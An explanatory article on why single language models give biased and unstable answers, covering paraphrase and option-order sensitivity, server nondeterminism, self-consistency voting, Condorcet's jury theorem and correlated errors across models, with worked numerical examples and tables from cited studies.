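# Why single language models give biased and unstable answers, and what combining several of them achieves

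## What bias and instability mean, and why asking several models might help

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people who ask them a question usually take the one answer they get. In *Brainstorming Brings Power to Large Language Models of Knowledge Reasoning*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that "relying on a single perspective can lead to biased and unstable results". They propose putting the same question to several models and combining the answers.

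Bias is error in the same direction each time someone asks the model. Instability is a change in the answer when only the wording, the order of the options or the run has changed. A model can have both faults, and a method that fixes one may not fix the other.

### Where a model's perspective comes from

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, and as the temperature rises it picks less probable ones more often. Since each new token depends on all the earlier ones, a small difference near the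 start can change the whole answer.

The probabilities come from training and from the prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting how documents continue, including books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. In post-training, they adjust it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the answers they prefer become more probable. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, then shifts the probabilities again. It often includes instructions from the company running the product that the user never sees.

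A model's perspective is the way it tends to answer. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe it as a position built up in layers by the collected texts, tuning, hidden instructions and the live conversation. A layer can shift the position without anyone intending it. For example, the filters for C4, a large collection of web text, were meant to remove harmful content but also removed African-American English. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that the same model judged political figures differently depending on the language of the question.

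Makers differ in what they put into each layer. Qin and colleagues point out that organisations train on private collections as well as public ones, so their models do well in different subjects. This is the basic reason to expect a second model to add something. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that any single model underrepresents the world's data, skills and people, and that further training is a poor fix because tuning a model for one skill can damage another. Part of their evidence is that a different model led each of three public leaderboards in November 2024. This describes only the models of that time, and they accept that better methods might one day close the gaps.

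### Why repetition cures only instability

Asking a model for a random number can reveal bias. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10. It returned 7 in 97% of the calls. Any single 7 is a valid answer, but a fair draw would give each number about a tenth of the time. Another 200 calls would not correct the bias, because they would just add more sevens. Combining different models could help. For numbers from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 most often, while the most common answers from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Pooling all six would spread the answers much more than repeating any one of them, although two share the same most common answer.

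A similarly small example shows instability. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3 the instruction "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. Every run produced the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs put the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 put it in "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different texts. The variation came from the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. Here both birthplaces are true, so the change is harmless, but in a long calculation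 a different token could change the result.

Statisticians separate the two faults with a formula, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply to language models:

error = bias² + variance

For a numerical question, the error is the average squared distance of the answers from the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Bias is the distance of the model's average answer from the truth, and variance measures how widely single answers scatter around that average. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose the true value is 100 and a model's answers scatter around 110 with a variance of 100. One answer has an expected squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. The average of four answers has an error of 100 + 25 = 125, and the average of a hundred has an error of 101. Averaging even more answers can lower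 the error by at most 1, because the squared bias of 100 remains.

Answers to a multiple-choice question cannot be averaged, so the usual method is self-consistency, which samples one model many times and returns its most frequent answer. This makes the result more stable by discarding less frequent answers. It also improves accuracy when the most frequent answer is correct, but when that answer is wrong, the method discards the occasional correct ones and the result becomes consistently wrong.

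All of this assumes a correct answer to measure against. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that "bias" always means deviation from some standard, which people seldom name. The correct answer is the standard for a sum or a point of law, but a question of opinion has no such standard, so there "bias" can only mean a consistent tendency to favor one view.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

An ensemble is any system that combines several answers, whether from different models or from one model asked several times. The classic argument that an ensemble should do better than its members goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, which a group decides by majority vote. Condorcet needs two conditions:

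- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

Three voters are enough to see the mechanism. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the voter who errs, and each has probability p²(1 − p). The sum is

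p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.7 this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so three voters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time. With p = 0.4 it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. When voters are wrong more often than right, the majority is less accurate than a single voter, and adding more voters lowers its accuracy further. If the voters always err together, the number of votes makes no difference.

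| Voters | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Always right or wrong together, 70% of the time right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 70% |

Language models satisfy neither condition reliably. They fall short of independence when their errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same questions more often than independent models would. If three models each get 70 questions out of 100 right and all fail on the same 30, the majority fails on those 30 too, so the second and third models add nothing. If their failures never overlap, at most one model is wrong on any question and the majority scores 100. The majority can also score worse than any of its members. If each pair of models shares 15 failures that the remaining model avoids, every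 model still gets 70 right, but two out of three are wrong on 45 questions, so the majority scores 55.

The correlation between each pair of models therefore does not determine how accurate a vote of three will be. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models, also makes this point. In the simplest model of correlation, questions vary in difficulty, but each is equally hard for all voters. In that model, the accuracy of three competent voters falls from 3p² − 2p³ to p, the accuracy of one voter, as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Correlation limits large panels too, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. If models are right 70% of the time and the hidden scores that determine whether each one errs have a correlation of 0.5, an infinitely large panel would still get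 about 23% of questions wrong. Researchers sometimes express such losses as an effective number of votes, the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the correlated panel.

The Stanford entry explains that human voters can make the same mistakes without communicating because their errors have common causes. Jurors who have heard the same lying witness, for example, will tend to err alike. For models from rival companies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes overlapping training data from the public internet, similar post-training on human feedback, and similar architecture as possible causes. The companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each contributes. It is easier to measure how much the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models choose the same wrong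 option when both are wrong, so that two good models do not look alike merely because both know the answers.

The competence condition can fail even for a model that is right 70% of the time overall, because its accuracy can vary between questions. Suppose that it gives the right answer with probability 0.8 on 80 questions out of 100, and with probability 0.3 on the other 20, which are misleading. Its overall accuracy is 70%. A vote over three samples raises that to 76%, short of Condorcet's 78.4%, and a vote over thousands of samples levels off at 80%, because the majority is then wrong on every misleading question. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that repeated samples of one model on one question, under fixed settings, meet the independence condition exactly. But those samples all share the model's lean.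 Adding a different model helps with the misleading questions only if different questions mislead it.

### Ways of combining, and what counts as a gain

Voting is one method among several:

- A majority vote returns the answer that more than half of the members give, and a plurality vote returns the most common one.
- Averaging takes the mean of the members' numbers, such as forecasts or estimates.
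- In a discussion, members read each other's answers and revise their own, as in the brainstorming that Qin and colleagues propose.
- Merging makes one new thing out of several, either by having a further model write a single answer from the members' drafts or by combining the internal parameters of the models themselves.
- Selection passes on one member's answer, chosen by a router before any model has run or by a reviewer afterwards.

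Each method has a weakness. Voting can reject a correct answer if only one model gives it. Qin and colleagues remark that a reviewer model needs more knowledge than the models it evaluates, but anyone who had such a model might just use it to answer the question directly.

Whether a method improves accuracy depends on whether it is compared with the average member or the best member. The average member is the mean accuracy of the models in the ensemble, and the best member is the accuracy of the strongest model. If three independent models have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, their average is 70% and their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The vote is 9.2 points above the average member but 10.8 points below the best member, and it takes three times as many calls as using the best model alone. Condorcet's theorem does not rule out this loss, even though all three models are better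 than chance, because it assumes equally accurate voters.

Beating the average member is therefore a weak result. It shows that the ensemble does better than a model picked at random from the pool, but the best member also does so whenever the models are unequal. Someone who already knows which model is strongest has a reason to run the others only if the ensemble beats that model. The average is still a fair baseline for a user who doesn't know which model to trust, and the best member's score can be inflated if researchers identify it on the same questions they use for the comparison. But an ensemble that scores below the best member can still be reported as a gain over the average. Qin and colleagues calculate the improvements in their tables relative to the average member.

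The last measure is the oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever at least one member gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of models on legal questions, compares it with the majority vote and the best member. Three independent models with 70% accuracy have an oracle score of 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%; if they always err together, the score is 70%. No vote or selection can do better than the oracle, since neither can return an answer that no member gave. A discussion or a merged answer could, in principle. However, the oracle requires the correct answers in advance, and its score counts lucky guesses as well as knowledge. Three people answering yes/no questions by coin toss would have an oracle score of 87.5%.

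## One question in many wordings: how unstable a single model's answers are

Two people who want to know the same thing will usually ask in different words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Same Question, Different Answers*) measured how often this changes a model's answer. They reworded questions with known answers, each in several ways that kept its meaning, and gave every version to 13 models. Average accuracy typically moved by only 0 to 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions received a different grade after rewording, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers.

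### Making and checking the paraphrases

The questions came from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

- SimpleQA has short factual questions (1,129 in the sample).
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions (511).
- GSM8K has school-level word problems in arithmetic (989).
- MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems (152).

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. Each request included either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual. Three filters then removed unsuitable paraphrases. The first rejected any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions asked for the same thing. The third used a separate model to check that each version logically implied the other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question survived.

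The 13 models ranged from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. All used deterministic decoding, as at temperature 0, so random sampling could not cause the differences. Four of the 13 models graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed. For mathematics, a program compared the final values and treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

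### Stable averages, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues use several measures of instability:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings.
- The flip rate looks only at questions that the model got right in the original wording, and gives the share for which the most common grade is no longer "correct". A second flip rate covers the opposite change, from not correct to correct.
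- The conflict rate, which they call non-determinism, is the share of questions whose wordings receive at least two different grades.
- The reliability gap is the difference between the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one wording and the share that it gets right on all of them.

GPT-4.1's results on 1,040 SimpleQA questions show how these fit together:

| Measure | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
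|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 38.3% |
| Mean accuracy over the wordings | 37.4% |
| Accuracy of a vote over the wordings | 38.4% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% |
| Flip rate, correct to not correct | 11.3% |
| Flip rate, not correct to correct | 7.2% |
| Conflict rate | 29.7% |
| Right on at least one wording | 49.2% |
| Right on every wording | 25.0% |

The three accuracies at the top are within a point of each other because the changes cancel out. GPT-4.1 got about 398 questions right in the original wording. The vote lost about 45 of these and gained about 46 of the other 642, so accuracy rose by 0.1 points although about 91 questions switched between correct and not correct. The rest of the mismatches, about 5% of all questions, were changes between a wrong answer and no attempt.

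Small models had the highest rates. Qwen 3 0.6B had a mismatch rate of 23.3% on MATH-500 and a conflict rate of 47.6% on GSM8K. Qwen 3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA with no change in accuracy, but its flip rates imply that only about half of those mismatches involved a correct answer. GPT-4.1's mismatch rates on the two mathematics benchmarks were much lower, at 3.1% and 4.9%.

Some of this instability may come from faulty paraphrases, since a rewording that changes the problem makes a reliable model look unreliable. Five people checked about 1,250 question pairs and agreed with the filters on 98% of those from TruthfulQA but only 92% of those from GSM8K. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge, agreement on GSM8K rose to about 98%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while that of the older, weaker GPT-3.5 stayed near 13%. Faulty paraphrases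 could therefore explain about a third of GPT-4.1's mismatches on GSM8K, but hardly any of GPT-3.5's.

Larger models were more consistent, and letting a model write out long reasoning before it answered also helped on average. With reasoning, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen 3 32B got right in every wording rose from 44.1% to 69.8%. On SimpleQA, however, the same model's mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

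### What other wordings can recover

The share of questions that a model gets right on at least one wording is an oracle score, with wordings in place of models. Faghih and colleagues interpret it as a sign of latent knowledge, meaning that the model has learned the answer but gives it only for some wordings. They argue that lucky guesses are very unlikely when a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. This argument is convincing when the answer is an obscure name, but less so when only a few answers are plausible, especially if the model gets eight or so attempts.

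A vote over the wordings is a simple ensemble of one model. It resembles self-consistency, except that the wording changes between answers instead of the random draw. Whether the vote improves accuracy depends on the baseline. On GSM8K it beat the mean accuracy over the wordings for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 89.7% over the wordings and scored 93.6% with the vote, but it scored 94.0% on the original wording alone. Across all four benchmarks, the vote beat the original wording in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark.

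The original wording may have an advantage because benchmark questions are public and a model may have seen the exact text in training. Faghih and colleagues reply that memorization cannot be the whole explanation, since models correctly answered many questions after rewording that they had first got wrong. Either way, a user's own wording is probably closer to a typical paraphrase than to a benchmark's edited text, so the gain over the mean is more relevant to that user.

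The competence condition of Condorcet's theorem fails on SimpleQA, where every model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. For 11 of the 13 models, the vote across wordings scored below the mean score of the individual wordings. Voting made the results more stable by discarding some of the few correct answers.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't use voting, which they call self-paraphrasing. The prompt tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give one final answer. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA, and six gave more correct answers with self-paraphrasing than without it. The table shows the share of each grade before and after for four of the seven models.

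| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

With self-paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points in accuracy with almost no new errors. That is about a fifth of the 11-point gap between its accuracy on the original wording and the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording. GPT-3.5 gained 3.1 points, but its wrong answers rose by 28.7 points. It mostly guessed more often, and the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. Qwen 3 8B shows the same pattern. Self-paraphrasing made these two models worse for users who prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

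### How much of the instability comes from grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have overstated sensitivity to prompts because their grading methods are too rigid. One common method takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without using the text the model writes. Another searches for an exact string, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Both methods can show a change in accuracy when a new prompt changes only the form of the answers.

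To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the task. With the rigid method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also became much more consistent across templates. On mathematics, where the rigid method already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

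This is strong evidence against large swings in average accuracy, but Faghih and colleagues do not report such swings. Their main finding is about individual questions, and there the two studies have similar results. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions and mixed on the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 48% had mixed answers. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign that templates hardly matter, but the 27% matters more to someone who asks a question only once.

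*JudgeSense* (2026) argues that using a model to grade answers may reduce a benchmark's sensitivity to wording, but that the grading model is itself sensitive to wording, and researchers need to measure this. The human grades in *Flaw or Artifact?* partly answer this objection, because they closely matched the grading model's.

### The order of the options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's accuracy, even if the wording stays the same. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark.

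Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that a common measure of this effect mixes two kinds of behavior. They put each question to 41 open models several times and rotated the options in between. Each option moved down one letter and the last returned to A, until all of them had stood under every letter once. They then measured how unevenly the answers fell on the letters, using the standard deviation of the letters' shares. It is exactly the product of two factors:

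spread of letter shares = order flip rate × positional skew

The order flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the rotation. The positional skew is the spread of the letters' shares on those questions alone. The other questions add nothing to the overall spread, because a model that stays with one option picks each letter exactly once as that option moves through the positions. If a model changes its option on 20% of questions, and the skew on those is 0.1, the overall spread is 0.02. A model that changes its option on 10% of questions with a skew of 0.2 has the same overall spread.

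A model that always answers A is biased toward that letter, so the option it picks changes each time the options are rotated. Rotating the options exposes this bias as disagreement among the answers, which combining them can reduce. Repeating the question with the options in one fixed order would never expose the bias.

More accurate models changed their answers less often, and the changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. To reduce these changes, Ok and colleagues paired each order with its reverse, multiplied the two probabilities for each option, and chose the option with the highest product. This reduced the number of order-dependent questions by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out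 of ten of these new cases, the wrong answer was the option the model had chosen most often before the probabilities were combined.

A preference for certain letters does not explain every change. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Moving only the options that the model rated almost impossible, while the plausible ones kept their letters, still changed 15.3%.

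### The same prompt again

The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature 0, as it did in the 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt. The cause was rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines attributes the variation in a model's answers to the size of the batch of requests a server processes together, which changes the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. When the server is handling many requests, each part of the processor can do a whole sum by itself. When there are few, it can be faster to split one long sum between several parts and add up the pieces at the end. A common alternative explanation is that the processor does many calculations at once and adds the results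 in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this for language models, because the same multiplication repeated 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers, but a user can't control what other people send.

The company fixed this by keeping the order of additions the same for any number of requests. All 1,000 runs then produced the same text. The fix made the server slower. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. Rewording the prompt can still change the answer, because the model then performs a different calculation.

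*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares the effects of repeating and rewording prompts at temperature 0. When researchers repeated identical prompts to GPT-4o mini, the number of different texts was 24% of the number of runs, and when they reworded the prompts it was 57%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 9% and 27%. Rewording thus had a larger effect, but even identical prompts produced different texts. Some of the changes that Faghih and colleagues attribute to wording may therefore have come from the servers. This part is probably small, because most differences between two texts do not change whether the answer is correct.

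### Measurements on newer models

None of the 13 models in the paraphrase study is newer than 2025. Later models often get so many exam questions right that their answers have little room to vary. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, detailed instructions from an expert persona, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, so fewer than 3% of its answers can have switched between correct and incorrect from one prompt to another. Shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on performance either. But results on a test that a model has nearly mastered don't show how it behaves on harder questions. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2026 study of four commercial models by Tamba that could detect position bias only when accuracy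 was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Ok and colleagues also tested three recent OpenAI models on multiple-choice exam questions. They ran one ordering of the options twice, a control that many studies lack.

| Model | Answers that changed when they repeated the same order | Answers that changed when they reordered the options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
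| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question. Without the repetition control, a reader could have blamed the order of the options for changes that would have happened anyway. In the table, Luna also changed its answer to an identical question about ten times as often as Sol, so a recent model is not necessarily stable.

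Tasks that call for judgment leave more room for answers to change. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then reworded the instructions three times. Between 11% and 16% of the labels changed, although the model's finer ratings usually moved by no more than one step. *AlienBench* (2026) tests open-ended invention by asking for a description of a life form on another planet. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. The highest score came from a prompt that asked for an "organism", while two that asked for a "creature" scored below 4. Each average covers only ten responses, and the two words may suggest different things, so not all of this difference is instability.

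Many current models also no longer let users turn off random sampling. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and both OpenAI models it tested rejected a temperature setting, while the Gemini models accepted the setting but ignored it. The effect can be large when a model gives marks. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), models graded the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, gave 65% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of 1, did so for only 13%, and one student's total varied by 5 points.

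## Many samples from one model: the mistakes that repetition keeps

Self-consistency makes a model's answers more stable, but it keeps any mistake the model makes most of the time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and tested it on arithmetic and common-sense questions.

### How self-consistency works

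The method has three steps:

1. The prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. In 2022 it did so by showing worked examples, eight of them for arithmetic.
2. The program samples many complete solutions at a temperature above 0, so that the reasoning varies. Wang and colleagues drew 40 for each question.
3. The program reads the final answer from each solution, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer that occurs most often.

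The baseline was a single solution at temperature 0. On the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much smaller model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, UL2 scored 0% with and without voting, because voting cannot recover a correct answer that the model almost never produces.

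Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the solution. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with a plain vote, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to its solutions.

Voting still helps reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, compared one sample with a vote over 512 samples. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students. In a model name such as Qwen3-8B, the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

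| Model | Test | One sample | Vote over 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 68% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |

These gains are large, but they take many extra tokens. Qwen3-8B needed 100 million to gain 14 points on AIME. Easier tests leave little room for improvement. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6% but used about 15 times the tokens, though another model, rather than a plain vote, picked the final answer.

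Fu and colleagues also tried keeping only the 10% of solutions with the highest model confidence in their last part. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the AIME score from 97.0% to 99.9% but lowered the HMMT score from 92.9% to 88.9%. They warn that relying on so few solutions is risky if the model is biased.

### When the wrong answers agree

One AIME 2026 problem is to count the ways of rearranging six objects that restore the original order when applied six times. The answer is 396. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives an example in which 4 of a model's 16 samples gave 396 and the other 12 all gave the same wrong answer, 1, so the vote returned 1.

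Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, argue that this is a general problem. Test-time compute is the calculation a model does while answering. They drew 20 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. On many of the questions where the vote was wrong, every wrong sample gave the same wrong answer. Larger models and reasoning models gave less varied wrong answers.

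Shen and Yao compare this concentration with an even spread over the wrong options, a baseline that is too easy to beat. They chose questions on which a wrong answer had won the vote, and a wrong answer is more likely to win when the wrong answers agree.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses a better control, comparing each Qwen3 model with itself with reasoning switched on and off. Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong samples on the same question match. For example, if four wrong samples say 12 and two say 15, then 7 of the 15 possible pairs match, or 47%. Matches were more common with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on each benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Nine of the comparisons had enough questions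 that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and on those questions alone, matches were still more common with reasoning on in all nine.

Reasoning also made mistakes rarer. The share of questions that fewer than half of the samples answered correctly fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500 the two effects cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

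Althoubi then tested whether weighting the votes by signs of confidence, such as token probabilities or the length of the solution, would help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### The truth margin

Whether more samples help on a particular question depends on what Shen and Yao call the truth margin:

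Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

- p is the probability that a sample is correct. For a panel of different models, it is their average accuracy on the question.
- 1 − p is therefore the expected share of wrong votes.
- κ (kappa) is the fraction of those wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer.
- Δ (delta) is the expected lead of the correct answer over that wrong answer, as a share of all votes.

As the number of independent votes grows, the probability that the correct answer wins approaches 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if Δ is negative. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) derives the same result for samples from a single model.

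Suppose each vote in two panels is right 40% of the time. In the first panel, all wrong votes go to one answer, so κ = 1 and Δ = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In the second, the wrong votes split evenly between two answers, so κ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. The table shows how often the correct answer wins, with ties broken at random.

| Votes | κ = 1, margin −0.2 | κ = 0.5, margin +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
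| 3 | 35.2% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 50.4% |
| 101 | about 2% | about 82% |

The margin is positive when p exceeds κ/(1 + κ). When κ = 1, this is Condorcet's requirement that p exceed 1/2. If the wrong votes split evenly among the three wrong options of a four-option question, κ is 1/3 and p only needs to exceed 1/4.

Drawing more samples from the same model with the same prompt changes neither p nor κ, so it cannot change the sign of the margin. In the rearrangement problem, the margin estimated from the 16 samples is 4/16 − 12/16 = −0.5, and a thousand more samples would probably make the wrong answer more certain to win the vote.

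Negative margins are common. With nine samples per problem, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates* found that GPT-4.1-mini gave a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one on 28.4% of problems, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 27.2%. On harder questions the share can be higher. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled two small models without reasoning training 64 times on each question of GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because the losses are often small. If a model is right 5% of the time on a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 5 points, but if it is right 60% of the time, voting can raise it by 40.

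Users cannot recognize a negative margin by looking for disagreement among samples, because a strongly biased model usually repeats the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 samples that graduate students had collected. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was still weakly related to accuracy for every model and test, but it is a poor reason to trust a single answer.

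### Reasoning for longer, and choosing between one's own answers

Repeated sampling is one way to use more computation on a question, and reasoning is another. Shen and Yao also tested whether reasoning corrects a model's initial answer. They asked a model for an answer without reasoning, then had the same model solve the question with full reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of initially wrong answers that the model repeated after reasoning. MuSR has questions about short stories, and DetectBench has puzzles with clues hidden in a text.

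| Model | Test | Wrong without reasoning | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 43.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.1% | 34.9% |

The results for MuSR are the most striking, but a model is more likely to repeat an error by chance when a question has few options. Some MuSR questions have only three options, so a model that guessed again at random would pick the same wrong one a third of the time. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning changed about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's initial wrong answers, though not always to the correct one. The table also does not show that the initial answer caused the later one, since the same question may mislead the model with or without reasoning.

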